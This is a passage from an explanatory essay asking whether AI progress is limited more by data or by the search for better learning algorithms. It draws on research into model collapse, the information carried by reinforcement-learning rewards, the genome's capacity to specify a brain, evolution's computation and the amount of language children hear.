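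### Changing the order and the selection of data

If computation matters, a model can learn more from the same facts in one arrangement than in another. Finzi and colleagues tested this on records of games from the chess website Lichess. They made two versions of each record with the same information, one with the moves before the final position and one with the moves after it. Working out the final position from the moves is routine, but predicting the moves from the final position requires some idea of how the game could have got there.

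The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, except when little compute was used, where the two orders gave similar results. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on two other tasks. The models did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but those that had seen the final position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, and some of that structure may not help with a given task.

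They also compared text, chess games and small images under the same computing budget. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. This fits the common observation that training on text helps with a wider range of other tasks than training on images does.

For larger datasets they used scaling laws of the Chinchilla type. With unlimited computation, the estimated epiplexity of a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens approaches a ceiling proportional to

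$$\mathcal{D}^{\,1-\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the exponent on data in the scaling law, about 0.28 for Chinchilla. Ten times as much data then raises the ceiling about fivefold. When computation is scarce, ten times as much computation on the same data raises the estimate by a factor of only about 1.5. On this reckoning, as long as the learning algorithm stays the same, computation extracts more from a dataset for a long time, but with diminishing returns and towards a limit that only more data can lift.

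The choice of data matters too. Finzi and colleagues reanalysed earlier training runs that used Adaptive Data Optimization, a method that continually shifts training towards the parts of a dataset where the loss is falling fastest. The models had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 125 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Compared with ordinary sampling, the method improved performance on seven tasks and on two other text collections, and the data it selected had higher epiplexity. The higher epiplexity is almost guaranteed by the method, since data on which the loss falls fast tends to leave a large area under the loss curve. The better performance is more informative, but it comes from a single comparison.

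### Training a model on its own output

Zenil and colleagues are much more sceptical about what a model can gain without outside help. Suppose a model $Q$ writes text and a successor $R$ trains to predict it. The successor's expected loss is

$$H(Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

where $H(Q)$ is the unpredictability of the text and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $R$ departs from $Q$. The successor can't change $H(Q)$, and the other term is smallest, at zero, when $R$ equals $Q$. A perfect student of the model is a copy of the model.

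A copy trained on a limited sample tends to be worse than the original. In the simplest case, each generation draws $N$ samples from the previous one and adopts their frequencies as its own probabilities. Diversity, often measured as the chance that two random draws differ, then shrinks on average by a fraction $1/N$ per generation. With 100 samples per generation, only about 37% of the original diversity is left on average after 100 generations. This is a form of model collapse, the tendency of models trained on other models' output to lose rare cases and magnify errors.

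Outside data can prevent this even if its share of the training data keeps shrinking. In a model with no sampling noise, Zenil and colleagues show that outside-data shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all of the original error. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too quickly and leave half of the error permanently. The share of synthetic data at any one time is therefore a poor guide to whether a process will stay consistent with the facts.

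One experiment illustrated the difference between learning from self-generated bits and learning from true ones. It used 48 hidden rules from a list of 11,250, each of which generates a string of bits. For each hidden rule, the learner saw the first eight bits and then updated 14 times. In the closed version, each update involved choosing a rule that fitted the evidence, using it to generate another bit and adding that bit to the evidence. In the other versions, the learner was given the true value of one more bit in each round, either at a random position or where its best candidate rules disagreed most.

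| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on later bits | Hidden rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own current rule | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true rule, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true rule, at the most disputed position | 100% | 100% |

All three learners agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency did not indicate progress. The outcome matches what a count of bits would predict. Picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits, and the closed learner had eight. The learner that chose its questions needed five more on average. The experiment illustrates the argument well but hardly tests it, because the closed learner had no way to discover a mistake.

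In another of their experiments, more search produced better predictions from the same data. The learner saw only 16 bits, while the search for rules that fitted them was allowed to consider longer and longer programs. With the longest programs allowed, giving every rule that fitted an equal vote predicted 74.8% of later bits correctly, against 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits. The comparison favours the search, though, because it worked from a list that contained the true rule, while the network started from scratch.

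Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly. Some researchers have argued that language models approximate it, and Zenil and colleagues tested 26 models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, on strings of digits. They compared each model with a simple code that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture of programs that gives this code a tenth of its weight can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code on its worst string, and the median model was 36.5 bits behind.

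So none of the models behaves like that particular mixture. But a mixture that gave the code less weight could fall further behind, and over 256 digits three of the models settled at a roughly constant distance of 7 to 13 bits. The test also covers only one artificial task in one format, and it provides little evidence about whether a model can improve itself.

### What nothing in the data implies

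The two papers agree on much of the theory, although they appear opposed. Both accept the data-processing inequality, and both hold that computation can make information usable when a learner already has it in some form. Zenil and colleagues don't count self-play as an exception to their argument. AlphaZero generated its own games, but rules it could not change determined who won. A proof checker provides a similar outside check in mathematics, as does a computer that runs and times a program. The models in Finzi and colleagues' experiments likewise learned from automata and chess records, not from their own guesses.

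Finzi and colleagues disagree with Zenil and colleagues about what ordinary training to predict data will achieve. Finzi and colleagues argue that predicting data with limited computation can push a model to discover patterns and methods that appear nowhere in the program that made the data. Zenil and colleagues reply in effect that many different mechanisms can produce the same data, so fitting the data doesn't identify the true one. They want systems that build explicit candidates, such as equations, programs or causal models, and test them against something independent. They call this symbolic model synthesis and allow that a neural network might learn to do it internally. They also write that leading developers have begun to adopt such methods, and name the AI systems Fable and Astra as examples. Their claim that language models cannot improve themselves therefore applies to closed imitation,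 which no leading company needs to rely on.

Both sides accept that computation can't supply facts that don't follow from what a program already has. Given enough time, a program can work out the best chess move in any position because the rules imply it, but even a billion games of self-play wouldn't reveal which openings Garry Kasparov liked. Similarly, much of what an AI system would need to know about a particular customer, a disease or a new material has to come from data.

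Particle physicists use simulations to work out consequences of a theory that nobody could calculate by hand. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, note that a full simulation of one collision takes one to ten seconds and that an analysis may need one to ten billion of them, which would take a single processor 30 to 3,000 years. Neural networks can speed this up by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. But the synthetic data can't show whether the theory's predictions are correct. To test them, physicists need measurements from the Large Hadron Collider, which produces 40 million collisions a second. The detector systems have microseconds to select which collisions to record, and no later analysis can recover what they failed to capture.

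### How much a score can teach

Reinforcement learning trains a model on a score for what it did. For a language model the score is often a simple pass or fail, for instance whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the score is

$$h(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information per attempt on average, and it does so when the model succeeds 50% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, a success provides 6.6 bits because it is so unlikely, but 99 attempts in 100 are failures that provide about 0.014 bits each. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt, so the model needs about twelve attempts to receive one bit. If the model always passes or always fails a task, the score provides no information.

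A model can get much more information from imitating a written solution than from a score on its own attempt. If the solution is 1,000 tokens long and each token gives the model only a tenth of a bit of new information, the solution carries 100 bits. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would have to write over 1,200 attempts to get as many bits from their scores. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of imitation, because many of the bits in a written solution concern wording rather than whether the solution works, which is all that a score measures.

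A score for each step raises the limit, since ten separate marks can carry up to ten bits. AlphaZero got even more information from each game. The result (win, draw or loss) carries at most 1.6 bits, but the search also produced a preferred move at every turn. In a game with 80 turns and 30 legal moves at each, specifying those moves takes up to about 390 bits. The extra bits came from computation, because looking ahead showed which moves were stronger under the rules. Self-play also kept the difficulty about right, because AlphaZero's opponent was always as strong as AlphaZero and the result was rarely certain in advance.

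The score also has to be independent of the model. Where no checker exists, a developer might use another language model to do the scoring, but the two models may share blind spots. Zenil and colleagues found some sign of this in their tests on digits. They isolated the part of each model's predictions that no mixture of their programs could explain. This part correlated more strongly between models from the same family (0.47) than between models from different families (0.29). They call the finding exploratory because they chose the test after seeing another result.

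### Selecting an ability or adding one

AlphaZero started from random weights, but reinforcement learning for language models usually starts after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later training may then only select something the model could already do. Suppose a pretrained model has 1,000 ways of approaching a type of problem, uses them equally often, and only one works. The model will use that one about once in 1,000 attempts, and identifying it takes ten bits of information. Training that reinforces successes could therefore raise the model's score from 0.1% to nearly 100% with very little information, because the model had already learned the method in pretraining.

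In training on a single example, a model attempts one problem thousands of times. The obvious explanation for any broad improvement that results is that the model learns to favour a habit it already had, such as checking its work, which then helps with many other problems. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, it contains at most ten bits. That is too little information to contain a general skill in algebra, but it might be enough to make the model favour an existing habit.

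Zero-data training, in which a model also invents its own problems and a computer checks the answers, is closer to AlphaZero. The rules of a programming language can replace the rules of chess, and running a program can reveal consequences that the model had not worked out. But the name is misleading if the model was pretrained, because it starts with what it learned from trillions of tokens of human text.

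One way to tell selection from addition is to give the original model many more attempts. If it succeeds with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. If the original model can solve nearly everything the trained model can, given a few hundred attempts, training has mostly made its existing abilities more reliable. If it still fails after many thousands of attempts, training has probably added something.

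Selection can still add up to something new. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, each from 1,000 options. The original model would get all ten right about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, so with only a single score at the end, it would practically never have a success to learn from. If each stage has its own score, the model needs about 1,000 attempts per stage, or 10,000 in all. It can then do a task that the original model would not have completed in any realistic number of attempts, although the original could have made each choice individually. Whether reinforcement learning can do this for a given subject depends largely on whether someone can arrange the tasks so that success at one stage makes the next possible.

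Whether computation can supply the missing information also depends on how quickly each candidate can be scored. A computer can test 500 candidate programs in minutes, but a company that tries one marketing plan a month would take more than 40 years to test 500 plans, and a faster processor would not shorten that time.

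## What the genome and evolution show

Evolution is a slow search, because each trial takes an organism's lifetime. It still produced the human brain, and the inherited instructions for building one are short. People who think AI progress is limited by the search for better programs take this as proof that a small program can learn as well as a person. Their argument depends on how much of the brain's ability those instructions account for, and on how hard it was for evolution to find them.

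### From three billion letters to 7.5 megabytes

DNA is a chain of paired chemical units called bases. Each pair can take four forms, so it holds two bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used this figure to estimate the size of the program that wires the brain.

| What he counts | Bits | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole genome, 3 billion base pairs | 6 billion | 750 |
| The tenth of the genome that has a function | 600 million | 75 |
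| The tenth of the functional part that wires the brain | 60 million | 7.5 |

The size of the whole genome is well established, because biologists have sequenced it. Most cells carry two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little information.

Biologists estimate how much of the genome is functional by comparing the genomes of different mammals. If a stretch of DNA has changed less than chance would predict, natural selection has probably been removing mutations from it. One such estimate is that 8.2% of the genome is functional. ENCODE, a large survey of what DNA does in cells, found biochemical activity in about 80% of the genome, but a stretch can be active even if its exact sequence doesn't matter. The lower figure is more relevant for counting the bits in a design, because a stretch that can mutate freely holds no instructions the organism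 needs. Even functional DNA can hold less than two bits per pair. Three pairs in a row can form 64 combinations, but these stand for only 20 protein building blocks and a stop signal. Specifying one of those 21 options takes about 4.4 bits instead of six.

Yudkowsky offered no measurement for the last factor, the share of functional DNA that wires the brain, which he put at a tenth. Many genes that shape the brain also do work elsewhere in the body, so there may be no separate share to measure. But the argument doesn't depend on this factor, because the weights of a leading AI model, by Patel's estimate of their size, take up about 13,000 times as many bits as the whole genome.

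Even 7.5 megabytes of genome is more than 900 times as long as Karpathy's script for training a language model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects those megabytes to contain the kinds of things AI developers write in code, such as learning rules, the network's layout and a definition of reward. They would also have to specify reflexes and the control of functions like heart rate.

### Too small to list the connections

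A full list of the brain's connections would be vastly longer than the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, counts about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or $10^{14}$ connections in all. Picking out the target of one connection from $10^{11}$ neurons takes 37 bits, so the list would need

$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

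This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for the cortex alone, with about $10^9$ bits in the genome and at least $10^{15}$ in the connections.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which ones connect takes about 90,000 bits and would fit easily in its genome, which can hold 200 million. The human genome is too small to hold such a table for the human brain, so it has to contain rules that produce the connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, although such a grid would do little of interest.

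Zador thinks these rules contain a lot of knowledge about the world. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador therefore describes evolution as an outer learning loop around what each animal learns in its lifetime. The data for the outer loop were the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. If he is right, the genome somewhat supports the data view, since people may need little data only because their ancestors went through so much.

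The size of the genome limits how far this explanation can go. However much experience shaped it, the part that wires the brain can pass on only 60 million bits by Yudkowsky's estimate, about as much as the plain text of a dozen novels. That is far too little to store detailed facts, but it could hold a very useful inductive bias. For instance, an instruction to pay attention to anything that looks like a face would steer a baby's learning towards people without describing anyone in particular. Zador's example is rat pups, which form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to make maps is therefore innate, but each rat has to learn what goes on the map.

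Zador suspects that a small genome is an advantage, because rules that have to be brief are more likely to work in new situations. He notes that the marbled lungfish has over 40 times as much DNA as a human, so the human genome could have been much larger. But this is weak evidence, because most of an animal's DNA may have no function.

### Compressing one network into another

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a short description can produce a network that works before any training. They used a small neural network as the genome and a large one as the brain. In the simplest version, each neuron in the large network has a ten-bit label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair of connected neurons produces the large network's weights.

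To find a good small network, the researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They reset the large network's weights to the small one's output and repeated the cycle 500 times. The small network has too few weights to memorise all of the large network's weights, so the procedure favours solutions with a simple pattern.

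| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10% right on either task. When the researchers shuffled the weights for the digit task, the score fell to that level, so the small network had captured how the weights were arranged as well as their typical sizes. On the video game BeamRider, the network still played well when compressed about 3,500-fold.

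Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah learned to run. After ordinary training, the cheetah often moved in odd ways, such as tumbling or gliding on its back. With fivefold compression, it ran normally and adapted much faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%.

The results on transfer to new tasks were mixed. Starting from a compressed network for digits made learning on pictures of clothing slightly slower than starting from random weights. But the compressed network for photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the original weights gave the same gain but meant transferring 92 times as many numbers. Most of what the two tasks had in common therefore fitted into a much shorter description.

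These results show that a network can be both capable and highly compressible, but they are weaker evidence that a short program can learn efficiently. On the photographs, the compressed networks started with higher scores but improved no faster than ordinary networks starting from the same score. The short description contained a skill, and the researchers left compressing learning rules to future work. The compression they achieved was also far below the 100,000-fold to million-fold compression that the cortex would require, although the smallest possible genome in their method grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

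Finding the shorter description also took more computation. For the photographs, the 500 cycles included 5,000 passes through the training images. The small network could copy what the large network had learned. Evolution lacks this advantage, because an animal's genome doesn't record what the animal learns.

### Sixty million bits as a learning problem

The Occam bound gives a rough idea of how much data it would take to identify a program of 7.5 megabytes. For an error rate of 1%, it requires

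$$m\approx\frac{0.69\times 60{,}000{,}000}{0.01}\approx 4\ \text{billion labelled examples}$$

There are $2^{60{,}000{,}000}$ candidate programs, a number with 18 million digits, and nobody could ever try them all. Four billion examples are few compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern training set. Taken at face value, these figures strongly favour the view that progress is limited by the search for better programs.

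The bound applies only loosely, though, because it concerns programs that answer yes or no, whereas the genome specifies a program that learns. Testing such a program means letting it learn something, so one example is closer to a whole childhood than to a labelled picture, and four billion childhoods would be much harder to collect. On the other hand, many different programs might learn as well as a brain does, and a researcher needs to find only one. The bound also rises in proportion to the size of the program, to about 40 billion examples if all the functional DNA counts and 400 billion if the whole genome does.

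Zador's quadrillions of animal lives exceed even the largest of these numbers. Evolution therefore probably had enough examples, if a life counts as one.

### What evolution spent

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search. Her median was about $10^{41}$ operations. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay that criticises the estimate, explains where it comes from. Neurons have existed for about $10^{16}$ seconds. Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time, most of them as simple as a tiny worm, and that each one's nervous system performed $10^4$ operations a second. Multiplying the three numbers gives

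$$10^{16}\times10^{21}\times10^{4}=10^{41}$$

The essay estimates that training PaLM, one of Google's largest language models in 2022, took about $10^{24}$ operations. Repeating evolution would take $10^{17}$ times as many.

Since $10^{41}$ is about $2^{136}$, evolution could have tried at most $2^{136}$ of the $2^{60{,}000{,}000}$ programs, even if testing each one had taken a single operation. It therefore can't have found the brain's program by blind search. Partial versions must have been useful often enough for selection to build on them, whereas a partly correct guess at a password is useless. Evolution's success is evidence that a search by small improvements can find a good learner, given enough time.

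The essay argues that Cotra's estimate is far too low because it counts only what happens inside nervous systems. Selection acts on the whole organism in its surroundings, so a faithful simulation might have to include every atom involved. The essay assumes $10^{28}$ atoms per person, ten billion people, a factor of a million for other life and the environment, and one operation per atom per second. It gives the total as $10^{70}$, but its assumptions multiply to $10^{60}$. Either total would make a full simulation infeasible.

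But a researcher who wants a learning algorithm doesn't need to simulate every atom or every worm. Both totals measure the compute needed to simulate evolution, and a more direct search could need far less.

Evolution's search might also be harder than its history suggests, because people can observe only a lineage that succeeded. Suppose only one in a million planets with similar early life ever produced a species as intelligent as humans. That species would still look back on an unbroken record of success, but the expected computation for the search would be a million times $10^{41}$. Octopuses and crows became clever on separate branches of the tree of life, which suggests that some of the early steps weren't flukes, but the last step, to human intelligence, happened only once.

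### How many bits selection can fix

Natural selection can add information to a genome only through differences in who reproduces. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of two parents with 16 children, two of whom survive to reproduce. Selecting one child in eight provides at most three bits of information. He puts the limit for mammals at roughly one bit per generation, shared among all of a species' traits.

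Others have reached similar or lower figures. In a 1995 paper, R. P. Worden calculated that selection on any one part of an organism's makeup typically adds a small fraction of a bit per generation. The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated in the 1960s that our ancestors had gained about 0.2 bits a year since the Cambrian period, which began some 540 million years ago. That comes to about 100 million bits, less than a fiftieth of the genome's capacity.

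In 1999, the physicist David MacKay found a much higher rate for populations in which sexual reproduction mixes the parents' genes. Such a population can gain on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation, where $G$ is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 10,000 bits. Worden replied that MacKay had assumed each gene adds independently to an organism's success, which Worden considers too unrealistic for the result to apply to any real species.

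Yudkowsky also combined the one-bit limit with the rate of copying errors to argue that at most 25 megabytes of human DNA can be meaningful. His first simulation didn't match this result, a second suggested that the entire genome could be meaningful, and he advised readers not to cite his calculation. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* points out that the simulation also seems to conflict with Worden's limit, which may depend on further conditions. The case that only a small share of the genome is functional therefore has to rest on the comparisons between mammals.

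There is no agreed way to measure how much information natural selection adds. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck, 2025) proposes a new measure based on how much can be learned about an organism from its environment, and vice versa.

If selection can add at most about one bit of information per generation, it added little in the step from ape to human. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated roughly seven million years ago, or about 280,000 generations. Selection could then have supplied at most about 280,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes, for everything that distinguishes people from the common ancestor, including upright walking and language.

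MacKay's rate would allow thousands of times more, but human and chimpanzee genomes differ too little for that. They are about 99% alike, according to UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025). The 1% difference is about 60 million bits, and most of it probably has no effect. UCSF's researchers studied regions that have changed ten times faster than expected since the two species split, and concluded that these gave human brain development an advantage. Zador adds that there is no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse's lacks.

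Most of the search had already led to the ape, so the small final step does not mean that the whole search was easy. But evolution's low rate of information gain suggests that a better method could need much less computation. In evolution, an animal's entire life affects the next generation only through how many offspring it leaves, whereas gradient descent computes a separate correction for every weight at every step.

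### Does the genome hold the whole description?

All these estimates may leave out part of the description of a person, because DNA can't build anything without an egg cell with working machinery and, in mammals, a womb. Lizard DNA in a human egg would almost certainly not produce a lizard. But the genome specifies the proteins that make up most of this machinery, and all animals share its basic parts. A worm with 302 neurons uses much the same machinery to read its DNA, so the machinery can't contain much of what is special about a human brain.

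Description length also depends on the language. Solving simultaneous equations takes one line in Octave, a language designed for mathematics, but is a small project in plain Basic. The genome relies on chemistry, in which proteins fold and molecules come together without further instructions, while a computer program would need instructions for these processes.

The standard reply is that switching languages adds at most a fixed length, the length of a translator between them. A translator for DNA could be a simulation of chemistry. Such a program might not be very long, because the laws of physics are compact, but it would be far too slow to be practical. The genome therefore shows that a short description exists, but AI needs one that also runs fast on a computer. Levin complexity accounts for this difference by counting running time as well as length.

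There is some reason to think a fast version exists. A program can imitate what a group of neurons computes without simulating their proteins. Cotra's median estimate, based on the computation a brain does in one lifetime, was $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred-trillionth of her figure for evolution. But that estimate depends on someone already having a learning algorithm about as good as the brain's.

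Another objection is that the size of the genome may be a poor measure of how much design a brain contains, because an embryo develops into an adult far more intricate than its genome. Very short programs can likewise have very long outputs. One Turing machine with only five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

Byrnes replies that unfolding a short program creates no useful design. His example is Minecraft, a video game that generates each world from a number called a seed. If a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular place takes 100 bits to specify, you would have to search about $2^{100}$ seeds to find a world that has it. Similarly, random DNA codes for random proteins, which are useless however intricately they fold. If a specific feature of the brain is innate and useful, some part of the genome has to account for it.

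Byrnes argues that learning during life is different because it produces new useful information. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since a brain keeps taking in data through the senses. If Byrnes is right, the genome's size limits how much of the mind is innate, and people must learn the rest.

### Whether people could find the program

A short program that can learn as well as a person exists, at least in the chemical language of the genome, but that doesn't make it easy to find. In 2022 the AI researcher Zhangir Azerbayev proposed that much of the disagreement about AI is over whether people could work out the algorithm for general intelligence in the human genome and rebuild it. He calls the claim that they could the legibility hypothesis, and presents the two sides as an imaginary dialogue.

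Gottfried, who believes the hypothesis, gives people a 95% chance of working out an equivalent algorithm. He points out that one programmer wrote the Python interpreter, a complex program of about a megabyte, so AI researchers together should be able to match the small part of the genome that concerns intelligence.

Edmund puts the chance at about 1%. Nothing in evolution favoured an algorithm that people could understand, so it may depend on ideas entirely alien to them. He thinks people would be unlikely to decipher an arbitrary program of that size. He notes that physicists have struggled to find a theory of everything even though they expect it to have a neat mathematical form.

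Both comparisons are imperfect. Whoever wrote the Python interpreter knew exactly what it had to do and could check each part within seconds. Nobody has such a specification for general intelligence, and testing a learning algorithm takes a training run. The comparison with Edmund's arbitrary program is too pessimistic, because the brain's program grew through small changes that each had to work, and it reuses its parts. Zador notes that the visual and auditory areas of the cortex have quite similar wiring, which suggests that one general design serves both. Researchers could also succeed with a different algorithm that learns equally well.

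Much depends on what the 60 million bits specify. The hypothalamus and brainstem have hundreds of small groups of cells with specialised jobs, such as reducing the body's heat production when food is short. If most of the bits specify details like these, the learning algorithm itself may be short enough for people to find. If the algorithm consists of thousands of parts that work only in combination, Edmund is probably right.

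Edmund accepts that the genome contains an algorithm for general intelligence. He doubts that people can find it, so he expects progress to come from large networks, gradient descent, and a lot of data and computation. People who agree on what the genome shows can still disagree about whether AI will need more data.

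## How much data a person learns from

A person's brain learns in a way specified by the genome, using data from their upbringing. Language is the easiest part of this data to count, and researchers can compare it directly with the text used to train models.

### Words heard and read

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough limits on the number of words a person takes in. Children in talkative surroundings hear about a million words a month, and children who hear little speech get about a tenth of that. The upper limit also includes two or three books a week from school age. For comparison, Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of language models from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words.

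| Person | Words so far | Qwen3's words per word of theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 4,500,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 450,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | 900,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears a lot and reads a lot | 400 million | 68,000 |

Other estimates fall between Frank's limits. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* equates 5 million words with up to a year of a child's input.

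A 20-year-old can hold a conversation, learn a trade and pick up an unfamiliar board game. If 400 million words are enough for that, alongside everything else a person starts with and experiences, then AI companies do not lack text. The comparison therefore favours the search view.

The ratios overstate the gap somewhat, because Qwen3 also learned 119 languages and dialects, programming, and more facts than anyone could remember. But current methods don't produce a human-like learner from a human-sized amount of text. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on so little text could at best produce incoherent text. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* reports that even the most impressive models trained on child-sized collections failed at basic questions that children master by age two.

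More data may help people too. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, 2023) found that children who heard more adult talk produced more speech. This is only a correlation, and talkative children may also get adults to talk more.

### What the senses add

Children learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a four-year-old has already seen about as much data as all the text on the internet contains. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his figure for each as about $10^{14}$ bytes. The estimate for sight multiplies 16,000 waking hours by the two million nerve fibres that lead from the eyes to the brain, at about one byte per second each:

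$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\times2{,}000{,}000\times1\approx1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

At four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text is $1.4\times10^{14}$ bytes, so by this count the gap disappears. But the rate per fibre is uncertain. An earlier version of the calculation, which *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces, assumed ten bytes per second per fibre and gave a total ten times as large. Other estimates put the whole flow from the eyes at one to ten million bits per second, or 7 to 72 trillion bytes by the age of four.

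Most of the data the eyes send to the brain is also repetitive, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. LeCun sees this repetition as an advantage of video, since a learner can only predict what it sees if the data contain regularities. Still, a person or model may learn very different amounts from a byte of video and a byte of text.

People born blind receive none of LeCun's $10^{14}$ bytes of visual data, yet they learn to speak, reason and work in demanding professions. They even learn much of what sighted people mean by visual words. In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman asked a blind girl of about three to "look up", and she raised her hands to explore the space above her, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. The girl had worked out that "look" means to explore with whatever sense you have.

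Children can also learn language without sound. Deaf children who grow up among fluent signers learn sign language at about the same ages as hearing children learn speech. Those without access to a language in their early years often have lasting difficulties with grammar. A modest amount of language therefore seems to matter more than a huge amount of sound.

This evidence rules out the idea that people need LeCun's full $10^{14}$ bytes, but it does not show that text alone would be enough, because nobody has ever grown up with only text to learn from. The nerves from a child's ears have about 60,000 fibres in total. At one byte per second each, they would carry 3.5 trillion bytes by the age of four, which is more than 10,000 times the size of a transcript of everything the child has heard. A blind child also learns from touch and movement. Helen Keller earned a university degree despite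 being deaf and blind, but she could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

### Bits received, kept and needed

A person can receive far more bits than they keep, and the number they need is a third quantity. In the password example, the thief receives a 256-bit hash, although 53 bits are enough to identify the password.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how many bits of information about the language an English speaker stores. For each kind of knowledge, they calculated a learner's initial uncertainty and subtracted an adult's remaining uncertainty.

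| Kind of knowledge | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds at 15 bits each | 750 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words and idioms at 10 bits each | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 at 300 bits each | 12,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 at 2 bits each | 80,000 |
| Sentence structure | 111 textbook sentences | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, and nearly all of it comes from the meanings of words. Mollica and Piantadosi treat each meaning as a region in a 300-dimensional space and assume that learning a word supplies about one bit per dimension. For word frequency, they asked 251 people to judge which of two words was more common. The participants were right 76.6% of the time, about what you would expect if they sorted words into four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word.

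The figure for sentence structure is small because it covers only how words group together. There are 16,796 ways to group the words of an 11-word sentence into nested pairs, so identifying the right one takes 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up these bits for sentences that share as little structure as possible.

Their full range runs from 0.8 million to 41 million bits. The lower figure applies if a child already has all 40,000 concepts and only has to match them to words. All these figures leave out which words tend to follow one another, how conversations work, tone of voice, and the accents and habits of particular speakers. They also leave out knowledge of the world. Someone can know what "bank" means without knowing how banks work. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people hold on the order of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, in memory as a whole.

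A keen reader's 400 million words come to about 17 billion bits of plain text, or perhaps 2 billion after good compression. Even the compressed figure is 160 times what Mollica and Piantadosi estimate a speaker stores about the language. If their estimate is roughly right, information theory does not rule out learners that need much less language than people do.

The dispute about AI concerns how many bits a learner needs, which varies between learners. A learner with no initial preferences would need at least 12.5 million bits to acquire 12.5 million bits of knowledge. One whose inductive bias favours the kinds of language people speak could need fewer. A learner with limited computation might need many more, just as the fast method for the light bulb needs more examples than the minimum.

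### Acting and asking

A child can pick up an object, drop it and ask what it is called, while a language model in pretraining can't choose what text it sees. The light bulb with 100 switches shows how much choosing examples can matter. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, nobody knows a quick way to find the ten working switches from random examples. But someone who can operate the switches can flip one at a time and see whether the bulb changes. If the errors are independent, repeating each setting about 90 times and taking the majority result identifies the ten switches with 99.9% confidence, in fewer than 10,000 trials and with almost no calculation.

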